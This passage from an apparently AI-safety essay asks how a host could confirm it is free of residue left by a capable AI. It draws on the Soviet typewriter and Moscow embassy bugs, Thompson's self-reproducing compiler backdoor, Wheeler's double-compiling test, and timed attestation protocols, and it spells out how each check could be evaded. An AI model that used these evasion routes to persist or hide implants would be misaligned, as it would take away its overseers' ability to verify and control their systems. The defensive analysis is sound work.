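Moving the equipment to Maryland let the searchers dismantle it in secret, with enough room and no opponent nearby to interfere. But ten of the sixteen implants turned up in later field inspections, so removal seems to have mattered most for finding the first one. Once the NSA knew what an implant looked like, trained people with X-ray equipment could recognise others on Soviet territory.

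The known good machines were harder to do without, because a searcher could recognize the coil as "extra" only by knowing how many coils a Selectric should have. The searchers also had far more time than an inspection team has on a visit, but it was still limited. Deeley was impatient enough to change managers partway through. The team had also used 10,000 sheets of a special X-ray film of which Polaroid made about 3,000 a year, and one analyst had been discouraging the wide use of X-rays because of the shortage.

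Without the ally's warning, the NSA would probably have found none of the sixteen that year. Before the warning, no one had planned to bring the equipment home. Neither the chimney antenna nor the Soviets' ban on using electric typewriters for their own classified work had led anyone to protect the typewriters. Maneki thinks newer radio equipment might have detected an implant, but only with luck, since it would have had to be tuned to the right range while someone was typing on a bugged machine with the bug switched on.

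The warning gave the searchers a reason to continue after the cipher machines turned out to be clean. It did not show them where to look, because the ally's implant was in a different kind of equipment and worked very differently from those in the typewriters. Even then, the technician said he had been lucky and could easily have missed the coil after so many days of looking at X-rays.

A host can get this kind of warning only if an earlier victim noticed something, so the first host in which an AI leaves a new kind of residue would not get one.

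There may also have been more implants than the sixteen that were found. The FBI tried to find out where each typewriter had been and who had used it, but the State Department routinely destroyed its records every two years. Removing the machines ended the leak but did not show what the Soviets had already read.

### A building that nobody could clear

The NSA could not ship the embassy's new office building home, as it could a typewriter. Construction began in 1979 under an agreement that let Soviet contractors supply the materials and put up the structure. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on Security at the United States Missions in Moscow* (1987), the Soviets made the concrete components off site with no American supervision, and 20 to 30 Americans watched 600 to 800 Soviet labourers on site. At their own new embassy in Washington, the Soviets accepted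 only concrete poured on site and had about 30 people watching 100 American workers.

The Americans had a warning here too, and a more specific one. Victor Sheymov, a defector from the Soviet security service, the KGB, told them in 1980 to stop building, according to *Introduction to 'Embassy Moscow'* (Hyde, 1990), a statement by the senior Republican on the House Intelligence Committee. He said that the KGB would put devices inside the concrete and steel, where nobody could remove them. Work continued for five more years, partly because American intelligence was confident that it could find and disarm whatever the Soviets planted. The Heritage Foundation's *The Crisis of Security at State* reports that Robert Lamb, the State Department's head of diplomatic security, later told Congress that officials had expected bugs from the start and had a strategy for finding them.

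Search teams put the strategy to a real test after construction stopped in August 1985. They worked around the clock, often without light or heating, and in silence in case some of the bugs were live. They found listening devices throughout the structure. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cleaning the Bug House* (2012) describes steel reinforcing bars that the Soviets had altered to serve as transmitters. The builders had also thrown wrenches, pipes and loose diodes into the concrete to confuse metal detectors and electronic scanners.

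This search found devices but could not show that it had found them all. The searchers had no clean copy of the building to compare it with, and the decoys made false alarms common. Searching also damaged the building. *Embassy Moscow*, Hyde's follow-up statement (1990), reports that engineers had begun to worry about the building's strength after so much cutting. Hyde added that the Soviets might have let the Americans discover a few devices so that the Americans would believe they had found them all. In 1987 an inquiry led by James Schlesinger, a former defense secretary, concluded that the United States did not yet understand the technology or the strategy behind it. Until it did, nobody could say how often a search would miss a device.

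### Clean, demolish or rebuild in part

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence concluded that significant doubt would always remain, and recommended demolishing the building, on which the government had already spent 23 million dollars. The CIA's *NSPG Meeting Re* (1987), a set of talking points for the agency's director, advised rebuilding significant portions, and replacing the whole building if time and money were no constraint. Schlesinger recommended replacing only the top three of the eight floors, perhaps with an annex for the most sensitive work.

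In October 1988 President Reagan decided to tear down the building and start again, saying there was no way to rid it of the devices. The Los Angeles Times article *Reagan Decides to Raze Bugged Moscow Offices* reported that his administration had considered building soundproof rooms inside the existing ones or demolishing only part of the building, but had rejected both options as less secure. The next administration reviewed the question and agreed with him, but Congress would not approve the money. Hyde listed the cost estimates in 1990 and warned that they were unreliable.

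| Option | Estimated cost | Soviet-built parts that would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the top three floors | $202 million | Foundation and five floors |
| Replace the top five floors | $225 million | Foundation and three floors |
| Demolish and rebuild on the same foundation | $270 million | Foundation |
| Finish the building for unclassified work and add a secure annex | $320–350 million | The whole building |

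Keeping the foundation was a risk. Sheymov had said that the KGB planned to tunnel to it and send devices up through the building. Officials answered that they could minimise the danger and that the Soviets might get into a new foundation too.

In December 1991 Vadim Bakatin, the head of the KGB, gave the American ambassador, Robert Strauss, the plans of the bugging system and some of the instruments. He hoped the United States could now finish the building. Strauss replied that people would believe Bakatin had given him three-fourths of the bugs and kept back the rest. American engineers could check the plans by opening a wall where they showed a device. But finding every device on the plans would not show that the plans were complete, which was what the embassy needed to know. Strauss thought Bakatin was honest, and he may well have been, but his honesty could not settle the question because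 he could hand over only what the KGB had given him.

By then the State Department had returned to a partial rebuild. Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that the department had asked to put secure floors on top of the existing structure, a plan one official called the "top hat". Russia agreed in June 1992 to let Americans do the work with American materials. Contractors took the building down to the sixth-floor slab and added four new floors and a penthouse, according to U.S. Embassy Moscow's *About the Embassy*. The construction firms needed top secret clearance, and armed American guards escorted the materials from Finland. The building opened in May 2000. Air & Space Forces Magazine puts the total cost at more than 370 million dollars.

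The government had stopped trying to prove that the old structure was clean. It replaced the floors it needed for secret work and used the lower ones for public business, assuming that someone might be listening there. Hugging Face also settled for a partial rebuild after the break-in of July 2026. Dividing a system this way works only if people respect the boundary, and Hyde doubted that diplomats could keep every sensitive remark upstairs. He also pointed out that even harmless office talk reveals quarrels and personal weaknesses, which help a spy service choose whom to recruit.

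Confidence in the new floors came from knowing who had made the parts and who had guarded them. Hyde favored a complete rebuild but admitted that nobody could guarantee it would stay free of bugs.

### An opponent with one advantage

The Soviet Union was roughly the equal of the United States, so the embassy case is limited evidence about a more capable AI. Schlesinger testified in 1987 that there was no longer any gap between the two countries' abilities in this field, and that the Soviets had been ahead in some areas. Their greatest advantage was in hiding things. Once the NSA had the implants, its engineers worked out the whole design, even though it included a type of memory they had never seen. They also identified the keys that the implants could not detect, such as the space bar and the hyphen.

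That understanding allowed the NSA to train inspectors and find ten more implants. A host facing an AI that was ahead in most fields might see residue without recognising it, or might recognise one example and learn nothing that helped it find the next. The Americans could also design and make replacements without Soviet involvement. A host could not count on the same independence if it relied on the same AI, or on software the AI had written, to build its replacements.

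## Thompson's corrupted compiler and the test with a second compiler

The NSA could replace the embassy's equipment without Soviet involvement. But a host that rebuilds its software from source code, the text programmers write, needs a *compiler* to turn that code into an *executable*, the file a computer runs. If the intervener altered the compiler, rebuilding can put the residue back.

Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, described the problem in his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984). He credited the idea to an Air Force review of Multics, an earlier operating system. His version leaves a backdoor in a program whose source code is clean.

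### How the compiler hides its own corruption

Thompson's attack relies on two facts about programs. The first is that a program can print an exact copy of its own source code, including any amount of extra code it contains.

The other is that an executable can contain information that has disappeared from its source. The C compiler is itself written in C, so an older version has to compile each new one. Thompson's example is \v, the code for the vertical tab character. The old compiler didn't accept \v, so he wrote the character's number, 11, into the compiler's source, compiled it and installed the result. He could then replace the 11 with \v. The compiler built from that source translated \v correctly, even though the source no longer contained the number.

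The attack combines these facts in four steps.

1. Thompson adds code to the compiler's source that watches for the Unix login program. When someone compiles that program, the compiler makes it accept a password known to Thompson as well as each user's own.
2. Anyone reading the compiler's source would notice this, so he adds a second piece of code that watches for the source of the compiler itself. It inserts both pieces into the new compiler.
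3. He compiles the altered source once and installs the result as the official compiler.
4. He deletes both pieces from the source.

An administrator who now recompiles the login program from clean source still gets the backdoor. Recompiling the compiler first doesn't help, because the corrupted compiler inserts both pieces into its replacement. Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code protects people from untrusted code. He added that he could have attacked another program that handles code, or the processor's microcode, and that such bugs are harder to find at lower levels.

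A host that had saved the compiler's executable before the intervention could compare it with the current one and see the change. The attack works on hosts whose only reference copy is the source, or whose saved executable was already corrupt.

David A. Wheeler, a computer scientist who developed a defence against the attack, has collected its later history on *David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*. Thompson actually built the corrupted compiler and tried it on colleagues, but he never released it outside. Because he made a mistake, it grew by one byte each time someone recompiled it. His colleagues noticed the extra byte and experimented until they broke the self-copying part, but Thompson wasn't sure they ever understood what they had found. Wheeler warns that a careful attacker would avoid this mistake, since it is easy to check that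 the compiler reproduces itself exactly.

Other attackers have corrupted programmers' tools more simply. In 2015 some iPhone app developers used a counterfeit copy of Xcode, Apple's development software, and the counterfeit added malicious code to their apps. The security firm FireEye estimated that it affected more than 4,000 apps.

### Compiling twice

In 1998 the programmer Henry Spencer posted a few sentences proposing a test with a second compiler. Wheeler worked out the idea in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2005), which covered only compilers that compile their own source. His doctoral dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2009), extended the test to other compilers.

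Two sound compilers almost always produce different executables from the same source, so comparing their output directly would be useless. But those executables should behave alike. If two C compilers each translate a program that prints the sum of 2 and 2, the files will differ and both programs will print 4. If the program is itself a compiler, its output is an executable, so two differently built copies of it should produce the same executable, byte for byte, when they compile the same source.

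Call the suspect executable A and its supposed source S. Let P be the source of A's parent, the compiler that supposedly produced A, and let T be a second compiler. Wheeler's test has two stages and a comparison:

stage 1 = compile(P, using T)

stage 2 = compile(S, using stage 1)

Then compare stage 2 with A, bit for bit.

Often the parent's source, P, is the same as the suspect's source, S. T then compiles S to produce the stage 1 compiler, which compiles S again to produce stage 2. The stage 1 file will differ greatly from A because T made it, but it should behave as S specifies. The stage 2 file should therefore be identical to a clean A. If A contains Thompson's two pieces of code, stage 2 will lack them and the files will differ.

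| Suspect compiler A | Second compiler T | Stage 2 compared with A |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | Identical |
| Corrupt | Clean | Different |
| Clean | Corrupt, and its trigger responds to this source | Different |
| Corrupt | Corrupt in a way that doesn't affect this source | Different |
| Corrupt | Corrupt in a matching way | Identical |

Only the case in the last row is falsely reassuring. T can even be malicious in other respects, such as by inserting backdoors into banking software, as long as it compiles this source correctly.

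Wheeler recommends that the defender first repeat the process that supposedly produced A and check whether the result is A again. A corrupted compiler can pass this check, as Thompson's would have without the extra byte. The check is still useful as a control, because a failure shows that the defender has the wrong source or settings, or that something in the process varies from one run to the next. Wheeler found such failures common, since many organisations don't record everything needed to recreate an executable.

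### What the test assumes and what it has found

Wheeler proved two main results with an automated theorem prover and checked the proofs with a separate program. The first is that if stage 2 equals A and the assumptions hold, A corresponds exactly to S. The second is that the two files always match under normal conditions, with no tampering. A mismatch therefore means that at least one assumption is false. It doesn't show which one, so the defender still has to find out whether the cause is an attack or an ordinary fault.

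The assumptions are fairly demanding:

- The parent compiler must be deterministic, meaning that the same input always gives the same output. Dates embedded in the output are a common obstacle. T doesn't have to be deterministic.
- T must treat the language as P requires, including any non-standard features that P uses.
- The defender must have the right source for both the suspect and its parent.
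- T, the computers that run both stages, and the tools that fetch and compare the files must contain nothing that would alter this test.

Wheeler calls a component "trusted" when the defender has justified confidence that it meets the last condition. The root of trust here is T and everything it runs on. Unlike the owner of an Ivanti gateway, the defender can choose all of this and run the whole test on computers the intervener never touched.

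Wheeler tried the method on four compilers: tcc, a small C compiler; a small Lisp compiler; a deliberately corrupted Lisp compiler; and GCC, a large, widely used C compiler. He added the corrupted one at the request of a member of his doctoral committee, and the test exposed it. The work on tcc also revealed a defect in how it converted 8-bit values. Wheeler acknowledges that GCC took much longer. He and a colleague made many attempts that they thought should have succeeded, then had to work out why each had failed.

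These trials show that the method can be used on a compiler of realistic size. They give little evidence of how often it would catch a capable attacker, because they included only one corrupted compiler and Wheeler knew about it in advance.

Even a perfect match shows only that the executable corresponds to the source. Somebody still has to read the source, which can be misleading. Wheeler cites a 2015 demonstration by Scott Bauer, Pascal Cuoq and John Regehr, who wrote innocent-looking code that triggered a compiler bug and opened a security hole in sudo, a program that grants administrator rights. Both the source and the compiler could come from honest people who had overlooked the bug. An intervener that knows more compiler bugs than its host has more such opportunities, and reviewers, whether people or AI models, have to search the code for them.

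### Reproducible builds and very small beginnings

*Reproducible builds* extend the comparison from compilers to software in general. A build is reproducible if anyone who follows the same instructions with the same source gets the same package, byte for byte. If people in different places rebuild a package and their copies match the published one, an intruder in the publisher's build system cannot have altered it without also affecting their builds. At SolarWinds, a maker of network management software, intruders used a program called SUNSPOT to insert a backdoor into the Orion product while the company was building it. Wheeler argues that verified reproducible builds would counter such attacks.

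Debian, a large Linux distribution, aims to make every package reproducible. The developers of Tails, another operating system, publish instructions for users to reproduce its image, and the Yocto project automatically tests whether every build is reproducible. Most of the work is removing accidental differences such as timestamps and random file order. Commercial interest is weaker. Simon Butler and colleagues interviewed software practitioners and managers for a 2022 study and found that firms valued reproducible builds as good engineering but saw no tangible commercial benefit.

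When exact reproduction is too difficult, Wheeler recommends a looser test that ignores differences unlikely to affect how the program runs, such as dates or an extra .gitignore file, which normally lists files for a version-control tool to skip. He concedes that an attacker could put a malicious program in that file, but says the original source would then have to contain code that runs it, which would look very suspicious. The looser test is reasonable for deciding whether to install an ordinary package. It is less safe against an intervener that may also have written the source and is good at making suspicious code look normal.

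Reproducible builds don't solve Thompson's problem by themselves. If all the rebuilders use the same corrupted compiler, they will all produce the same corrupted package.

*Bootstrappable builds* address the risk of a corrupted compiler by starting from a program small enough to check by hand. That program builds a slightly more capable one, which builds the next, until the chain reaches an ordinary compiler. The builder-hex0 project starts from Hex0, a notation that writes a program's bytes as pairs of digits, and can now build an operating system kernel and then a C compiler. GNU Mes, a small C compiler with a similar purpose, has helped to halve the size of the unreadable executables from which the Guix operating system builds itself. Their size had already been halved once before.

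In January 2026 Laurent Huberdeau published *A Fully Reproducible C Toolchain Rooted on POSIX Shell*, which describes a toolchain that starts from the standard command language of Unix-like systems. Several programs can run that language, so a defender could repeat the first steps with more than one of them. Wheeler's test has spread more slowly. The only real-world application he describes on his page, apart from his own work and students' theses, is to GNU Mes.

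The smallest hand-checked program still has to run on a processor. Gadi Evron (2009) raised the general objection on the Secure Coding mailing list, arguing that the question of trust continues up and down the chain, beyond the compiler, until people take something on faith. Wheeler replied that "compiler" can reasonably include many of the surrounding components.

That reply works for software because anyone can compare two files, but Wheeler accepts that comparing chips is fundamentally harder. Researchers showed in 2016 that someone at a chip factory could add a backdoor as small as a single logic gate, and chip designers often have no legal right to see inside the ready-made parts they buy. One partial answer is a computer that Gabriel Somlo built on a chip whose circuits the owner configures after purchase, so the chip's maker knows less about how it will be used. In 2020 it ran at about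 65 megahertz, which is far slower than an ordinary computer but fast enough to run a test if the defender can wait.

### If the intervener reached the second compiler too

Wheeler's test requires that nobody has corrupted T in a matching way. John Knight and Nancy Leveson had already tested programs that different developers wrote to the same specification. When one program failed on an input, the others were more likely than chance to fail on it too.

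Wheeler answers that his test looks for Thompson's attack, which takes clever, deliberate programming. He argues convincingly that two teams are extremely unlikely to produce the same self-copying backdoor by accident. He also considers it extremely unlikely that someone deliberately corrupted T to match, but here he relies on the definition of "trusted", which requires justified confidence that nobody has done so. That confidence is in doubt if the intervener could have reached every compiler the host can obtain.

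Such an intervener could use the same backdoor for every compiler. Suppose it produced A by secretly replacing the clean source S with a corrupted version. It can alter T to make the same replacement whenever T compiles S. Stage 1 will then behave like a corrupted compiler, and stage 2 will match A. The intervener could also leave every compiler alone and corrupt something they share, such as the operating system that runs the test or the program that compares the files.

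The defender has several ways to make this harder. One is to use an old compiler from a disc the intervener never touched. To defeat the test, that compiler would have to contain a trigger for source code that nobody had written when the disc was made. An obscure compiler may have escaped the intervener's attention, and Wheeler suggests keeping one secret so that attackers cannot study it. The defender can also write a new compiler after the intervention, when the intervener can usually no longer adapt. It can be slow and produce slow programs, because it only has to compile the parent's source correctly.

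These replies have drawbacks. An old or simple compiler may be unable to compile modern source, in which case the defender needs a chain of intermediate compilers. Someone writing a new compiler needs an editor, a working computer and a way to turn the first version into an executable. As with replacement equipment, the host cannot leave the work to the intervener or to a copy of the intervener.

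Choosing at random helps only if some clean compilers remain. Suppose 20 compilers are suitable and the intervener has corrupted 15 of them in a matching way. A test with one randomly chosen compiler misses the corruption 75% of the time. Tests with three different compilers all miss it about 40% of the time (15/20 × 14/19 × 13/18). Random choice forces the intervener to corrupt many compilers in advance, and Wheeler points out that each additional one increases the risk of discovery.

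### When agreement stops adding confidence

A defender can run the test with several second compilers, but, as with the server owner's second scan, the full benefit comes only if their misses are independent. With the same figures as before, there is a 20% chance of corruption before any test, each second compiler has a 10% chance of missing it, and there are no false alarms. If corruption is present and the misses are independent, the chance that n second compilers all miss it is 0.1ⁿ.

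Now suppose that half of each verifier's 10% comes from a shared cause, such as an altered operating system on all the test computers. Let c be the chance of this shared failure, here 5%. Let r be the chance that a verifier fails for its own reasons when there is no shared failure, here about 5.3%, which keeps the total for one verifier at 10%. The chance m that all n verifiers miss the corruption is then:

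m = c + (1 − c)rⁿ

If m replaces the miss rate, 1 − d, the formula for a clean result gives the chance that the compiler is corrupt after all n verifiers agree.

| Verifiers that agree | Chance of corruption if misses are independent | Chance of corruption with the shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 1.3% |
| 3 | 0.025% | 1.24% |
| 10 | Less than one in a billion | 1.23% |

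If a single cause could corrupt all the verifiers, almost all the benefit of extra verifiers comes from the second one. However many the defender adds, the chance of corruption stays above pc / (pc + 1 − p), where p is the chance of corruption before any test and c is the chance that the intervener reached something all the verifiers share. If p is 20% and c is 50%, that limit is about 11%.

GNU Mes developers rebuilt their compiler on three Linux distributions with three major versions of GCC, and later with tcc, and got the same file every time. Wheeler welcomed the result but thought it raised confidence only to a limited extent. The three distributions used the same family of compilers and shared many other components, including the Linux kernel. One more run on an unrelated operating system and processor would probably raise confidence more than several runs on other Linux distributions.

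### A valid signature on a malicious package

Software publishers increasingly release packages with a build attestation, a signed record of which build service produced the package and from which source. The attestation covers a single build, whereas Gligor and Woo's protocol concerns the state of a whole device. An attack in May 2026 showed that such a record establishes little about the package's contents.

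The target was TanStack, a project that publishes packages on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript code. According to GitHub's security advisory *GHSA-G7CV-RXG3-HMPX* (2026), attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages within about six minutes on 11 May. The malware stole passwords and keys from anyone who installed it. It also looked for other packages the victim maintained and republished them with the malware inside.

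The attackers submitted a proposed change to TanStack, and a badly configured automatic task ran their code with the project's own permissions. That code planted altered files in a cache, a store of components shared by several tasks. When the genuine release task later loaded the cache, the attackers' code read a temporary credential from the build machine's memory and used it to publish. The attackers hadn't forged TanStack's identity or changed its publishing instructions.

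The resulting attestations were valid. *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026), a statement from SLSA, the project behind a widely used build security standard, says they listed the correct build service, source repository and release task. A customer who checked all three would have accepted the packages. Both publishing runs had ended in failure, which was a better clue, but customers' standard tools don't check for that.

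The SLSA project points out that npm's built-in attestations meet only Level 2 of its standard, not Level 3 as several reports said. Level 2 requires a hosted build service and an authenticated record. Level 3 also requires the service to isolate builds, so that one can't poison another's cache or reach the signing secrets. The project has an interest in defending its standard, but its claim that Level 3 would have blocked this route is plausible, since the attackers needed both the cache and the credential. It also concedes that isolation doesn't rule out malicious source code, and that moving to a higher level shifts trust from each developer to whoever runs the build platform.

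Independent rebuilders don't share TanStack's cache, so their copies would have lacked the malicious file. Where a build is reproducible, comparing those copies with TanStack's would have revealed the difference. But if the attackers had got the file accepted into TanStack's source, every honest rebuilder would have reproduced it, and all the copies would have matched.

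## Gligor and Woo's protocol for proving a device free of malware

Wheeler's test needs a computer that the intervener has not altered. A host that distrusts every computer it owns must first clean one and know that it has succeeded. Gligor and Woo (2019), in *Establishing Software Root of Trust Unconditionally*, claim a method for this that works no matter how much computing power the intervener has. A small separate device, the verifier, sets a suspect machine's memory to content it selects, then tests whether the machine contains all of that content and nothing else.

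Gligor and Woo call the result unconditional, meaning that it doesn't rely on secret keys, trusted hardware such as a TPM, or limits on the adversary's computing power. It needs only correct specifications of the machine and a source of true random numbers outside it. This is the strongest claim made for the weaker party in any of the cases compared here.

### Filling the memory with random data

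Perito and Tsudik (2010), in *Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure*, wanted to update the software of cheap devices, such as industrial sensors, that might already contain malware. They proposed that the device should first erase everything and prove that it had done so. Their *proof of secure erasure* takes up the first two of these four steps:

1. The verifier sends exactly as many random bits as the device's writable memory can hold, and the device stores them.
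2. The device sends all the bits back, and the verifier compares them with the originals.
3. The verifier sends the new software, which overwrites the random bits.
4. The device confirms that it has received the software, with a checksum if the link is unreliable.

Suppose hidden code takes up s bits of an n-bit memory. The device then has n − s bits left to store the verifier's n random bits. That space can represent at most 2ⁿ⁻ˢ of the 2ⁿ messages the verifier might have sent, so the chance of returning the right message is at most 2⁻ˢ. If the hidden code is a single 32-bit instruction, the chance is at most about 1 in 4.3 billion.

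This argument doesn't depend on how clever the hidden code is, because neither computing power nor knowledge of undiscovered software flaws helps anyone guess random bits. In effect, the host rebuilds the device and gets evidence that the old contents are gone. *Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers* (2019) points out that this is useful when a device changes hands: the seller knows that private data is gone, and the buyer knows that no malware remains.

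The argument depends on the displaced bits not being stored anywhere else. Perito and Tsudik assume that the intervener can't change the hardware, since an extra memory chip could hold the bits. They also assume that the device communicates only with the host during the test, since malware could otherwise store the bits on another computer and fetch them back. The short programs that receive and return the data must be in read-only memory.

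The protocol is also slow, because the entire contents of memory must cross the link twice. Perito and Tsudik reduce the traffic by letting the device return a short value calculated from the random data, but they lose the guarantee against an adversary with unlimited computing power.

### Timing a checksum

*Software-based attestation* is meant to verify a device's contents from a short answer and the time the device takes to give it. Two well-known schemes are SWATT (2004) and Pioneer (2005). In SWATT, the verifier sends a random seed, which the device uses to work out the order in which to read its memory. The device returns a checksum of what it read, and the verifier, which knows what the memory should contain, calculates the same checksum. Malware could keep a copy of the memory words it replaced and redirect reads to that copy, but each redirection takes time, and the verifier rejects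 late answers.

In 2009 Castelluccia, Francillon, Perito and Soriente published attacks on several schemes of this kind. Perito and Tsudik summarise the weaknesses. Some schemes checked only the memory that holds code, so malware could hide in the memory for data and run by stringing together fragments of legitimate code. Some checksums were so simple mathematically that an attacker could calculate the right answer over altered memory. Attackers could also compress the legitimate code, put malware in the freed space, and decompress the code whenever the checksum needed it. Perrig and van Doorn, who had helped design SWATT and Pioneer, published a refutation in 2010. Gligor and Woo accept that the early designs met their own goals, which were narrower than proving a whole machine clean.

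A more basic problem was that the designers had written the fastest checksum program they could, but had not proved that nobody could write a faster one. A more capable intervener who did so could use the time saved to hide malware. Verifiers also allowed some slack, typically between 0.2% and 2.6% of the expected time, because a program's running time varies slightly from run to run. Pioneer's checksum took 765 seconds on average on one board with a 1 GHz processor. Even 0.2% of that is about 1.5 seconds, or 1.5 billion clock cycles.

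### Gligor and Woo's test

Gligor and Woo keep the stopwatch but choose a calculation that, within their model of a computer, has a provable minimum cost.

1. The verifier asks the machine's start-up program to load the verifier's chosen content. This includes a test program, code that prepares the processor, and constants to fill the remaining memory. The start-up program may be malicious, so the verifier doesn't assume that it obeys.
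2. The preparation code turns off interrupts, which could take control away from the test program, and features that make timing vary. The machine then waits.
3. The verifier sends a challenge made of fresh random numbers. The machine loads them into its general-purpose registers, the small stores inside the processor, so that none is left free.
4. The test program calculates one number from the challenge, every word of memory and the registers that hold the processor's settings. It sends that number to the verifier.
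5. The verifier accepts only if the number is correct and arrives within the time limit.

Malware that skips part of step 2 changes some of the content the test program reads, so the program returns the wrong answer. To survive, the malware would have to produce the right answer using less memory or less time than the unmodified test program, which would leave it space to hide or time to act.

This is why the honest program must be both the fastest and the smallest possible. Every clean machine fails if the verifier sets the time limit below what any program can achieve, while a limit above the true minimum can't exclude a faster program that uses the remaining time for something else. The verifier therefore needs an exact figure and a program that matches it. Knowing the minimum only up to some unknown constant factor, as is common in the theory of computation, isn't enough.

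### The randomized polynomial

Gligor and Woo found such a calculation in the evaluation of polynomials. An ordinary polynomial of degree d has the form

P(x) = a_d·x^d + … + a₁·x + a₀ (mod p)

where "mod p" means the remainder after division by a prime number p. *Horner's rule* evaluates it without calculating the powers of x separately. It starts with the highest coefficient, multiplies by x, adds the next coefficient, and repeats until none is left:

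P(x) = (…(a_d·x + a_{d−1})·x + … + a₁)·x + a₀ (mod p)

Each step takes four instructions: a multiplication, an addition and a remainder after each. Running the loop takes two more per step, and every instruction takes one unit of time, so the evaluation takes 6d time units. Gligor and Woo prove that no other program can match this one in both time and storage in their model, which has a fixed word length and the integer, logic and branching instructions of real processors.

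For the test they use a *randomized polynomial*, in which the contents of memory supply the coefficients:

H(v) = Σ (vᵢ ⊕ sᵢ)·xⁱ (mod p), for i from 0 to d

sᵢ = Σ rⱼ·(i + 1)ʲ (mod p), for j from 0 to k − 1

Here vᵢ is the content of word i, and the challenge consists of x and the k random numbers r₀ to r_{k−1}. The operation ⊕ compares two numbers bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. The machine calculates each sᵢ when needed and combines it with vᵢ, so that even a word full of zeros contributes an unpredictable value. Any k of the sᵢ are statistically independent, so knowing k − 1 of them reveals nothing about another.

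For example, let p be 13 and let the memory hold three words, v₀ = 5, v₁ = 0 and v₂ = 9. The challenge is r₀ = 3, r₁ = 4 and x = 2. This gives s₀ = 7, s₁ = 11 and s₂ = 2, and combining these with the memory words gives 2, 11 and 11. Horner's rule starts with the last of these values. First, 11 × 2 + 11 = 33, which is 7 modulo 13. Then 7 × 2 + 2 = 16, which is 3 modulo 13, so the correct answer is 3. If malware has changed v₁ from 0 to 1, the answer is 1.

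With so small a prime, malware could guess the answer one time in 13. The general bounds are:

- The program needs k + 22 words of storage: 14 for its instructions and k + 8 for its data.
- It needs (6k − 4)6d time units.
- An adversary who uses less space or less time has at most a 3/p chance of returning the right answer.

To establish the last bound, Gligor and Woo divide an adversary's options into three cases. It can guess the result, with a 1/p chance of success; run an entirely different program and hope to get the same number; or begin the honest calculation and try to predict its result. Even if the adversary can rewrite its program instantly after seeing the challenge, its chance of success is at most 3/p.

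With k = 64 and p = 2³¹ − 1, the largest prime that Gligor and Woo's method can use with 32-bit words, the program takes up 86 words and needs 2,280 time units for each word of memory it reads. The chance that cheating succeeds is at most 3/p, or about 1 in 716 million.

Gligor and Woo's time formula appears to give too high a figure. It multiplies the time needed to produce each sᵢ by the time needed for a Horner step. But the program they describe produces one sᵢ and then takes one Horner step, so the two times should be added. That gives about (6k + 2)d, or 386 time units per word in the example. Their measurements fit the sum better. On their test board, moving from fixed coefficients to k = 64 made the run about 60 times longer, while the sum predicts 64 times and the published formula 380 times.

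A verifier that took its time limit from the formula could therefore give malware nearly six times as long as it should. To avoid this, the verifier could time the program on a clean machine of the same type, or on a trustworthy simulation of one. Gligor's later paper, *What's Necessary to Establish Malware Freedom Unconditionally?*, takes that approach.

The running time is tolerable. Gligor and Woo estimate about 700 seconds for the board's 512 megabytes of memory, roughly 6% less than the fastest Pioneer run on the same hardware. They describe these measurements as preliminary, and they timed only the calculation without building the complete protocol.

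### Why every controller must take the test at once

A computer's network card, disk controller and USB controllers have their own processors and memory, and researchers have found malware or shown how to plant it in all three.

Suppose the verifier tests the network card first and the disk controller afterwards. While the disk controller waits, malware on it can write to the network card, which has already passed. Before its own test begins, the malware can erase the instruction it used. Both devices then pass, but the network card is infected again. Switching the other devices off doesn't solve this, because some cannot be off while the computer is on, and bad firmware can act between power-on and the start of the test.

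Infected devices can also help one another pass the tests. A fast controller could do part of a slow one's calculation and then restore its own memory in time for its own challenge. So the verifier has to start all the tests at nearly the same time and give the faster devices longer polynomials, so that the tests also end at nearly the same time. It rejects the whole machine if any device fails.

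With c devices, the chance that malware survives on any of them is at most 9c/p. For 16 devices and the same prime, that is about 1 in 15 million, and running the test twice reduces it to about 1 in 220 trillion. If the owner initially thought there was a 20% chance of residue, one pass would reduce it to about 1 in 60 million, provided every assumption holds. Because p is slightly smaller than the largest number a word can hold, the test leaves a small part of each word unchecked. The verifier then runs a simpler hash check over the full words, which doesn't need a time limit because nothing malicious is still running.

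Networked computers have the same difficulty as controllers. A machine still waiting for its test can reinfect one that has passed, then restart from a clean copy of its own software. An owner of a hundred servers would need to disconnect them or test them all at the same time.

The servers also cannot be used to verify one another. Gligor argues that a group of untrusted machines provides no more assurance than a single untrusted machine, however their results are compared. Agreement is useful only when at least one machine is trustworthy, and someone outside the group has to establish that. Repeated compiler tests had the same limit when they shared a cause of failure, and this is the extreme case, in which the intervener may have reached every verifier.

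### From the model to real processors

On real processors, division is much slower than multiplication, so a programmer can write Horner's rule as a short program that uses division or as a longer, faster one that avoids it. Gligor shows how malware could use this difference to survive. The verifier asks for the short program and sets its time limit to match. The malware loads the fast program instead, leaves some of the required content on the disk, and uses the time saved to fetch it when needed. In one implementation for Intel-type processors, the short program took 12.4 clock cycles per byte and the fast one took 3.69.

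Gligor includes the test program's own code in the content it checks, so that a different program gives a different answer. To set the tightest time limit, he suggests using STOKE, a tool that searches for the fastest version of a short program on a given processor. But STOKE searches partly at random, and failing to find a faster program does not prove that none exists. The intervener's programming skill makes no difference in the model, but it may matter on a real chip if the host relies on the best program its tools could find.

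A separate problem is that a device can easily defeat most erasure protocols if another computer does the work for it, as Bursuc, Gil-Pons and colleagues point out in *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements*. The usual defence is to jam the device's radio signals or put it in a metal enclosure. Gligor would instead divide its memory into segments and test each so quickly that no answer could arrive from another computer. The verifier would choose the segments in random order, so that malware could not move into one already tested and know it was safe there.

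Bursuc and colleagues apply similar timing to erasure. The device fills its memory with random data, and the verifier then asks for randomly chosen blocks, one at a time. Each reply must arrive before a distant helper could have supplied it. They prove that this works without isolating the device, but the guarantee covers all but a small part of memory. Malware that displaces 1% of the blocks escapes detection about 37% of the time after 100 requests and about 0.004% of the time after 1,000. If it displaces only one block in a million, it escapes 1,000 requests about 99.9% of the time, so the protocol is weak against an intervener that can write very small implants.

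### TrustCheckpoints

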